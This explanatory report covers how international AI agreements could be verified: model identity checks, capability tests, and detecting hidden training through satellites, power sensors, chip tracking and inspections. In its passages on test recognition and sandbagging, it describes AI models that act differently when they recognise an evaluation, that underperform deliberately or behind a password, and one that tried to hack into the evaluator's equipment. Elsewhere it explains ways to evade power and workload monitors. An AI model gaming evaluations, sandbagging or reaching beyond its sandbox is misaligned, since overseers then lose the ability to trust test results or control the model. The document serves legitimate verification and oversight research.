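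Comparing fingerprints can expose a reseller who passes off a cheap model as an expensive one. It would work equally well against a government that evaded a treaty by having a weak model tested and using a strong one, provided that inspectors could question the model in use. They could not if the government kept that model for its own staff. A model with extra training in one dangerous subject might also keep its old fingerprint, because the training need not change its answers to the unrelated factual questions used in the check.

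Cryptographic proofs would give stronger evidence. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a provider publishes a commitment to its hidden weights and instructions, then proves that a response came from them. The proof checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, the proof took 450 seconds on one chip.

With Song's default settings, the proof tolerates errors in just under half of the calculation, or false tokens in just under half of the answer. That is strict enough to catch a seller who uses a cheaper model throughout, but too loose for a capability test, because a developer who wants a low score may need to spoil only a few words of each answer. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would require 2,073 random checks instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

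A quicker method reveals some of the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while its own method took milliseconds. But each of the quicker proofs is about 3.4 megabytes, roughly half of which is weights from the checked part of the model and the hashes that authenticate them. The whole model is about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so about 8,000 checks of different parts could reveal all of it.

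### Models that recognise a test

A cylinder of uranium has the same enrichment whether or not an inspector is there, but an AI model receives its test as text, which often reveals that it is a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within months.

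A model can consider that a situation may be a test without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a narrower measure that counted only cases where signals inside the model linked recognising a test to a definite choice. It found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

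Two other experiments give some idea:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the situation as a test of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the change of wording that had looked most telling in earlier tests.
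- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

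A model that recognises a test can therefore look either safer or less safe than it is. This is a serious problem for a rule about behaviour, such as a requirement that models refuse to help with weapons. It matters less for a rule about ability, because a model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can. An ability score is misleading if the model deliberately underperforms or was trained to do so.

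### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. At the end of 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag when told to but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report. This is reassuring about spontaneous sandbagging, but it does little to address a treaty inspector's main worry, which is that a government will train a model to fail.

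Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead a second team, the auditors. The auditors had 160 hours of work in total to find the password-locked models by reading answers, trying different prompts and measuring signals inside the models.

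The auditors judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two cheating models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. The cheating models were especially hard to spot when their makers had trained them to copy a real weaker model, because their mistakes then looked natural. Checking internal signals worked better than reading the answers, but the honest models' odd behavior caused false alarms there too.

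The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from the test restored the full ability of both cheating models, but training on other kinds of task did not. The auditors still reached only two correct verdicts out of five, because the training sometimes improved honest models as well.

That last problem would matter less to inspectors than it did to the auditors, because inspectors need to find out what the model can do without having to prove that anyone hid it. The treaty could be based on the model's score after a fixed amount of training. A developer might object that the training had taught the model something new, so the parties would have to agree on the amount in advance. The inspectors would also need correct answers to train the model on. The auditors took theirs from a stronger model, which inspectors may not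 have if they are testing the world's most capable model.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-protected abilities may be easier to recover than those a model hides for reasons of its own. Their experiment can't give a reliable detection rate because it used ten models, one team of auditors and tasks with clear right answers. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that they may have more than the company believes.

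Reading a model's written reasoning might expose an intention to fail, but this check is getting weaker. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat to pass. AISI once set a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test equipment, and set off a security alarm. AISI treats its count of such attempts as a minimum, since its monitor may miss some. Inspectors therefore have to check unexpectedly good results as carefully as bad ones.

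### What a pass/fail report protects

A report of "below the limit" discloses one bit of information, as did the old enrichment monitors that could only confirm that uranium was low-enriched. It hides the model's exact score, which a competitor would like to know, and its answers, some of which might be instructions for a weapon. It also keeps the inspectors' questions secret, so the developer can't train the model to fail those specific questions.

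The protection weakens if inspectors can repeat the test with different limits. With seven pass/fail reports, each halving the remaining range, they could work out a score between 0 and 100% to within one percentage point. The agreement should set the limit before the test and restrict the number of retests.

A developer would also worry that the inspectors' test program might copy out the weights. Limiting the program's output to a short report makes this impractical, because a model with a trillion parameters contains about 16 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight, and each pass/fail result can reveal at most one bit. The developer will still want to read the program before it runs. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content as good practice, so both sides could examine the program while only the inspectors knew the questions.

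This secrecy would give governments less warning, because they could not see whether a model was far below the limit or just under it, or how fast successive models were approaching it. Reporting a broad band, such as which quarter of the scale the score falls in, would disclose two bits and restore some of that warning.

### Technology that leaves in the answers

A model's answers can help someone build another model, whereas the dust in a centrifuge plant reveals very little about the rotor. By training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, a developer can get some of the ability that makes the stronger model's weights and algorithms valuable without ever obtaining them.

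On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

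Model extraction uses a model's outputs to work out its secret details. To choose the next token, a model turns a list of internal numbers, perhaps a few thousand long, into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, and anyone who collects enough complete lists of scores can calculate the length of the internal list. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method to find that the internal lists of two small OpenAI models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. They also recovered the models' final layers, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20.

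The attack does not reach the deeper layers, which hold most of the weights. Cai and colleagues note that several providers have nonetheless withdrawn or restricted the feature that revealed the scores. They found that token probabilities, which come from the same scores, are better evidence of a model's identity than text alone, so these restrictions also make verification harder.

An inspection needs much less output from the model than distillation does. The test of 1,000 tasks at 2,000 tokens each would produce 2 million tokens, compared with a trillion in the earlier example of distillation. Even if each task took 100,000 tokens, the total would be 100 million, or 0.01% of that trillion. Identity checks need even less. A one-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a thousand of them would fill about two kilobytes.

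Even a few answers can do harm. Taylor and colleagues needed only one worked example to bring out an ability that a model already had, and a good set of solutions to the hardest tasks might help a rival that was close to solving them itself. The answers would also concern the subjects that the treaty treats as dangerous. Inspectors can avoid most of this leakage by scoring the answers where the model runs and taking away only the result. Ordinary customers are a much bigger source of leakage because they receive their answers in full.

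### Whether questions and answers are enough

Auditors have black-box access when they can only send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue against relying on it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors who can see the weights and internal signals can calculate which inputs are most likely to make a model misbehave, instead of guessing. They can also look for signs of what the model is computing and train it further. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, which would show them where to look.

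Taylor and colleagues' experiment supports the argument about training, since only training brought back the hidden abilities. It gives weaker support to the argument about internal signals, because those signals both helped and misled the auditors, who remained unreliable even with more access.

The main objection to giving inspectors access to the weights is security. An inspector who copied them would take away far more than a visitor to a cascade hall could memorize. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through restricted software, on the developer's premises or under legal penalties. Those safeguards suit an auditor subject to the same law as the developer, but the penalties would do much less to deter a foreign government that wanted the weights.

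Black-box access is cheap, and when the public can use a model, inspectors can repeat a test without warning to see whether the results still agree. But passing such a test shows only that its questions did not bring out the forbidden ability. Failing is much stronger evidence about whether the model has it, provided that the inspectors have ruled out cheating by the model.

Between public questions and a copy of the weights, there are several intermediate forms of access:

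| Access | What it adds | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a public service | Scores and identity checks | Material for distillation |
| Token probabilities as well | Firmer identity checks | Internal width and final layer |
| Training the model on guarded computers, with only the score released | Recovery of hidden abilities | Very little, if the guard holds |
| Internal signals in a jointly guarded room | Searches for concealment and weak points | Weights, if the guard fails |
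| Evaluators working inside the company | Records, staff and internal tests | Whatever the evaluators learn |

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the last form, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about safety, and mentions a first pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators can learn things that no set of questions would reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model. They would also learn a great deal about how the company works, so a government would be unlikely to give a rival's inspectors the same freedom.

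For a treaty between rivals, letting inspectors train the model on guarded computers is the better compromise. It gives them the method that worked best against deliberate underperformance without giving them the weights. But the two sides would find it hard to agree on what inspectors may run. A fixed list of questions needs approval only once, but inspectors who follow up a suspicious result will want to change their program as they go. Scher and Thiergart expect that specifying in advance which programs the two sides would allow and what the inspectors could see would be complicated.

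## Looking for undeclared AI work from outside and on site

A government that meant to break an AI agreement would not give inspectors the forbidden model to test. It could train the model in an undeclared data centre, or on declared chips that it claimed were being used for something else. Inspectors would need satellites and records of electricity use and chip sales to find a hidden building, and instruments close to the chips to find a hidden task in a building they already knew about.

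### Computing leaves no dust

Swipes work at enrichment plants because some gas escapes whether or not the operator wants it to, and the particles last for years. Computing also has physical effects that an operator can disguise but can't prevent. A working chip draws current, heats up and creates a magnetic field, all of which change with the work it is doing. Unlike the particles, these effects end as soon as the work stops, so an inspector who arrives the next day has nothing physical to collect. The remaining evidence is digital (logs, checkpoints and the weights themselves), and the operator can delete or rewrite all of it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so someone could carry the product of a forbidden training run out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

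For AI, the closest equivalent to a swipe sample from an enrichment plant is a recording that the inspectors' own instrument makes while the chips are running. Buildings and chips are easier to find afterwards than traces of the computation, because ten thousand chips can't be deleted like data.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often visible from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, explains what to look for in pictures with a resolution of half a metre or better. Cooling towers appear as blocks with a row of large round fans, and backup generators as evenly spaced pale boxes. Infrared pictures can also help, because a data centre in use may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day,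 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Neither kind of picture is likely to show whether the chips inside are doing AI work.

The research group Epoch AI uses such pictures, together with permits and company documents, to estimate how much power data centres use. For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, its method gave 200 to 500 megawatts (MW), and the published figure was 300 MW. Each H100 chip and its share of the equipment use about 1 kilowatt, so the estimate corresponds to 200,000 to 500,000 H100s. The site had about 200,000 chips. This range is too wide for a balance of chip-hours, but it can distinguish a site that could train a leading model from one that could not.

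Epoch AI also compares sites in rival countries. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the power capacity of the computing equipment at Colossus 2, then the largest operating AI data centre, at 946 MW. In November 2026, its *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest sites had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. An outside group could make this comparison without sending an inspector to either country.

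Pictures can also expose false statements. The company building a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April, and that what looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had been offered permits for 15. The same report warns that satellite pictures are much better for following construction than for following operations.

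All these sites are enormous and nobody was hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a site can be before outsiders lose sight of it. The table combines their descriptions with the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
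| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliably detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 MW. The evidence is thin because it comes from one computer program, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency with better pictures and more analysts might do better.

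Electricity records have the same problem. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most businesses use less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check each one. But a load of 0.1 MW is ordinary, since millions of business customers draw about that much. Electricity records reveal little about technology, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, recommends them partly because governments can share them more readily than other intelligence. An operator with its own generators would not appear in these records.

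These limits assume that the operator is not trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding places for 100,000 H100s. Putting them under the sea is technically possible, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult there. A mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building would be easiest, since nobody would notice its deliveries or staff. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out if a government works to conceal them. At the assumed speed, a site with 10,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

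Tracking chip sales is another way to look for hidden data centres, which still have to get their chips from somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million of the most capable AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million H100s working together could still perform 10^26 FLOP in three days.

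Sales records show who bought chips and how many. Companies regard this as a commercial matter, and it reveals nothing about how anyone trains a model. MIRI's draft treaty calls for collecting these records from manufacturers and distributors for several past years. It argues that even secret government programmes probably bought chips through traceable channels. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and use them in an unmonitored building.

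Chips could also help prove where they are. MIRI describes a method in which several computers at known locations send a chip a message and time the reply. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The method fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key and has another device reply in its place. Current chips do not protect the key well enough to stop a state from doing this.

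### Recognising training by its power use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. Training and answering users draw power in different patterns. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the power used to answer users varies at random.

The difference is clearer over shorter times. In each training step the chips calculate together, using a lot of power, and then use less while they exchange corrections to the weights. In a large cluster this cycle repeats about once a second. At the end of each step the chips update the weights, which a chip that only answers users never does. Power dips briefly during the update because the speed of the chips' memory limits how fast they can do it.

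Researchers have looked for these patterns at three distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and a few other quantities once a second. They collected readings from nine kinds of Nvidia chip and trained a program to recognise ML training. The readings contain no weights or training data. But the operator controls the software that sends them to the inspector, and could replay readings from a permitted job while running another.

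Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current sensor, which can belong to the inspectors, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on the supply to a whole data centre would be enough to detect AI training. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use of one and wrote a program to follow the once-a-second cycle even when its pace drifts. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

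| Instrument | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy in telling it from other work | 43% detected |
| Clamp on one chip's cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy in telling it from other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Meter on a simulated data centre (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% of five-minute recordings detected | 27% of five-minute recordings detected, 87% of runs within a day |

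The disguise that both chip-level methods found hardest to detect was training only a small add-on to a model and mixing this with real question-answering. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the dip in power when the weights change. The four disguises they tried also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so even a successful one would delay the operator.

The best way to evade the data-centre meter was to vary the amount of work in each step so much that no steady rhythm remained. This did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same data. In small experiments, the two strongest versions needed 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result. The version that needed 93% more hid the work better, and it accounts for the low figures in the table.

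Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to go off wrongly in 1% of five-minute recordings, which would mean about three false alarms a day. To reduce these, they combined a whole day's recordings into one test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The meter detects a rhythm that other work can also have, so a data centre that processes large batches of documents might look as if it were training. The results are a reason to build such a meter, but a treaty could not rely on it until someone repeats the test at a real data centre.

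### Comparing the chips with what the operator declared

The data-centre meter looks for a known rhythm, and the two chip-level methods learn from examples of training. A clever operator will look for a disguise that the examples do not include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of one H200 while it did only the declared work, such as answering users or idling, and had a program raise an alarm at anything different. The program was given no examples of training, but it still flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, usually within about three seconds.

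It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips and investigate only when alarms persisted or several chips set them off together.

An operator could also tamper with the recordings of honest work. Kimpson used 340 short recordings to decide how unusual a signal had to be before the alarm went off. When he added 18 recordings of training to them, the program missed every trace of one kind of hidden training. Nobody would have noticed the fault, because the program raised no extra alarms on honest work and still detected an undisguised training job, which inspectors might run as a test. Inspectors would need to be sure that the operator ran nothing extra while they made the recordings. Kimpson trained only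 a very small model, and he did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the alarm.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

It would be simpler to add up the electricity and calculate how much computing it paid for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this gives only a weak limit. The energy per operation varies, and the operator controls much of the variation, for example by choosing the numbers the chip multiplies and the voltage it runs at. The most hidden work that a meter cannot exclude is

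hidden operations = [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + slack] / lowest energy per hidden operation

Uncertainty about cooling, idling and other overheads gives an operator slack to hide work. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit could plausibly take between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy. If the operator uses only 1.0 per unit, it has 40 units of energy to spare. If hidden work takes only 0.8 units of energy per unit, the operator can do 50 units of it, and the meter reading will still be consistent with the declaration.

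On Nvidia A100 chips, the upper bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The bound is cautious, but the team also found a schedule that would hide at least 41% of the chip's capacity. The bound fell to 5.9% if inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions.

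If the 5.9% figure held at a site with 100,000 H100s, it would leave room for about 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, nearly twice the 10^26 threshold. Power readings are much better for identifying the kind of work chips are doing than for proving how much they did.

They may also reveal more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical emissions from chips to recover the structure of AI models, and even their weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256, so inspectors could use a slower instrument. That would probably protect the design better, but they did not test it. A meter for a whole data centre should reveal much less, mainly the times when large runs start and stop.

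### Network traffic and stored records

Traffic between chips can also reveal training. Training a model with 400 billion parameters produces about 800 gigabytes of corrections to share at every step, while an answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could look for heavy traffic between groups of chips that supposedly only answer users. Light traffic would be weaker evidence that no training is happening, because developers can train with less frequent exchanges. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train large models across distant sites with little loss.

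Traffic reveals more than any other trace because the cables carry weights, training data and customers' messages. The proposed devices would therefore store only hashes of the traffic, to be checked later in a guarded room, and would need to cover practically every cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* examines whether inspectors could block the other ways data might leave a building that belongs to the suspect. The paper assumes that the operator will exploit any gap, but only if the risk of detection is low. Unlike an attacker in ordinary computer security, who needs to succeed only once, the operator has to succeed every time because one discovery exposes the cheating.

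Logs are the cheapest evidence and the least reliable. A data centre can record which job ran on which chips and for how long, and MIRI suggests requiring this. The operator could write a false log, or delete a true one and blame a fault. If the operator has to hand over a hash of the log every hour, it can't change the entries later, but they may have been false from the beginning. Inspectors would need to compare the entries with evidence the operator does not control, such as readings from their own power meter. If the meter shows 80 MW at three in the morning, when the log lists the chips as idle, inspectors would have little reason to trust the log.

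Data in the chips' own memory lasts even less time, because each new job overwrites the data from the last one. Shavit's design, described earlier, therefore takes copies at random moments while the chips are working.

The operator can't delete what its staff remember. Baker and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that could each, if fully developed, verify compliance, and three of them depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened they are. A large training run needs many staff, which helps the inspectors, but a state willing to punish its engineers' families can more easily keep them quiet.

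### A visit that leaves the weights and code closed

No government has yet agreed to such visits, but existing proposals are detailed enough to sketch one. An inspector would not need to log in to a computer.

1. The operator provides an inventory with the serial number and position of every AI chip. Inspectors count the chips, check serial numbers at random and walk the whole building to make sure that no room holds equipment missing from the list.
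2. They examine servers for tampering, then seal the cases and any unused network sockets. They also put up cameras that watch the doors and the racks.
3. They photograph the power supply, the cooling equipment and the routes of the cables. Staff cover or switch off screens first. As at a centrifuge plant, the photographs could stay on site under the seals of both sides, because the way a developer connects its chips is valuable to competitors.
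4. They attach current sensors to a random selection of power cables and a meter to the main supply. If the agreement allows it, they also put hashing devices on the links between groups of chips and on the lines that leave the building.
5. The operator runs each kind of declared work while the sensors record it for later comparison. To prevent the trick that defeated Kimpson's program, inspectors would repeat some of this work on a jointly guarded computer and confirm that the chips had done nothing else.

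The count is manageable. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At one minute per server, ten inspectors would need about 21 hours.

The inspectors should own the sensors, but the operator would reasonably fear that a sensor was also a listening device. Lawfare describes how an intruder in a shared data centre could plant a spying device nearby or alter the hardware without sophisticated hacking. To ease that fear, the inspectors could bring several identical sensors and let the operator choose some to take apart and others to install. The detailed recordings could stay in the building, with only an alarm or an all-clear sent to headquarters.

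Short-notice inspections are less useful at an AI data center than at a centrifuge plant, where two hours is too short to undo illegal pipework. In two hours, an AI developer could stop a forbidden job, copy the weights to a drive and start serving users on the same chips, though it could not remove thousands of chips or rebuild the cabling. Surprise visits would therefore work well for finding undeclared equipment but poorly for finding undeclared work, unless instruments had been recording since the last visit.

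Some visits would be routine and take place at random. Others would follow a broken seal, a missing chip, a power pattern that did not match the declared work, or a whistleblower's report. Inspectors might visit an undeclared site because a satellite picture showed cooling towers on a small warehouse. That visit could be brief because, according to MIRI's draft treaty, "it will be immediately clear that it is a data center" to anyone inside. If the building turned out to be a secret military workshop, the inspectors could leave after glancing into each room.

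A government that requests a visit may not want to explain why, because evidence from a spy or an intercepted message can reveal how the government obtained it. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. An agreement could let each side make a few visits a year without giving reasons, but each would then worry that the other was using its visits to spy.

### How much access is enough

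Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, conclude that observation from outside cannot verify rules about computing. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but the same chips can do many kinds of work. They propose that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, with a neutral data centre to check the operator's hashes against the real data. Inspectors would have wide access to the equipment but almost none to its contents. Harack and colleagues expect the whole system to take a few years of serious effort. New monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to develop, while new security features inside the chips would take years.

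MIRI wants physical access sooner and would settle for simpler methods. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft treaty goes further. It would bring chips together in monitored buildings and require operators to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not establish. This rule suits the instruments, because a power meter can easily show that a chip is off but cannot reliably measure how much work a running chip has done. Honest owners would lose the use of their chips whenever the methods fell short. MIRI accepts that because it believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

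Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, that chip counts, outages and power use could show inspectors how quickly a country can gather computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better AI would let the other side extract more from the same data, including data it had stored years before. A government would restrict access for fear of this. Its rivals would then be less certain that it was complying, and politicians who disliked the agreement could demand still more access.

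Daley cites the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither side calculated its number from what seismographs could detect, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley proposes that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check exactly what the instruments collected, kept and passed on. He would limit the agreement to declaring large training runs in advance, with closer inspection only when evidence suggests a breach.

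The argument is persuasive for detailed power recordings and network data, which researchers have shown can leak secrets. It is less persuasive for a count of chips, which rivals can already estimate from sales records and satellite pictures. Daley admits that nobody knows whether monitoring can be filtered reliably against a hostile state. He also points out, in favour of more access, that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model, it is too late for a warning. Occasional visits in response to suspicion would often come too late, so even his limited agreement would need instruments that record continuously.

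Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers what is possible now by looking for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's whole nuclear programme. The IAEA compares a country's declarations with inspectors' findings and with information from other sources, such as news reports and trade data. Krawec rates a public database of open information about AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reports by developers as medium and that of compulsory hardware lists as low, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

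Her ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce. The easiest, a public database, is also the easiest to evade, because it would contain little about a converted warehouse with 1,000 chips. It would still help inspectors decide where to look, and a false declaration is harder to maintain when it has to agree with several independent sources.

Some US legislators have proposed much closer access than any of these plans give a foreign inspector. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026 it was not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other major proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up a federal regulator and evaluations.

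Evaluators inside a company could question staff, read internal test results and notice projects missing from the official list. They could also learn the company's secrets, but they would be subject to American law, and a company has less to fear from its own government than from a rival one. But China would have no reason to believe them if they said an American company was complying. At enrichment plants, the national authority keeps its own accounts and the IAEA checks them independently. Resident evaluators could do similar work for AI if foreign inspectors could check their reports against meters, seals and chip counts of their own.
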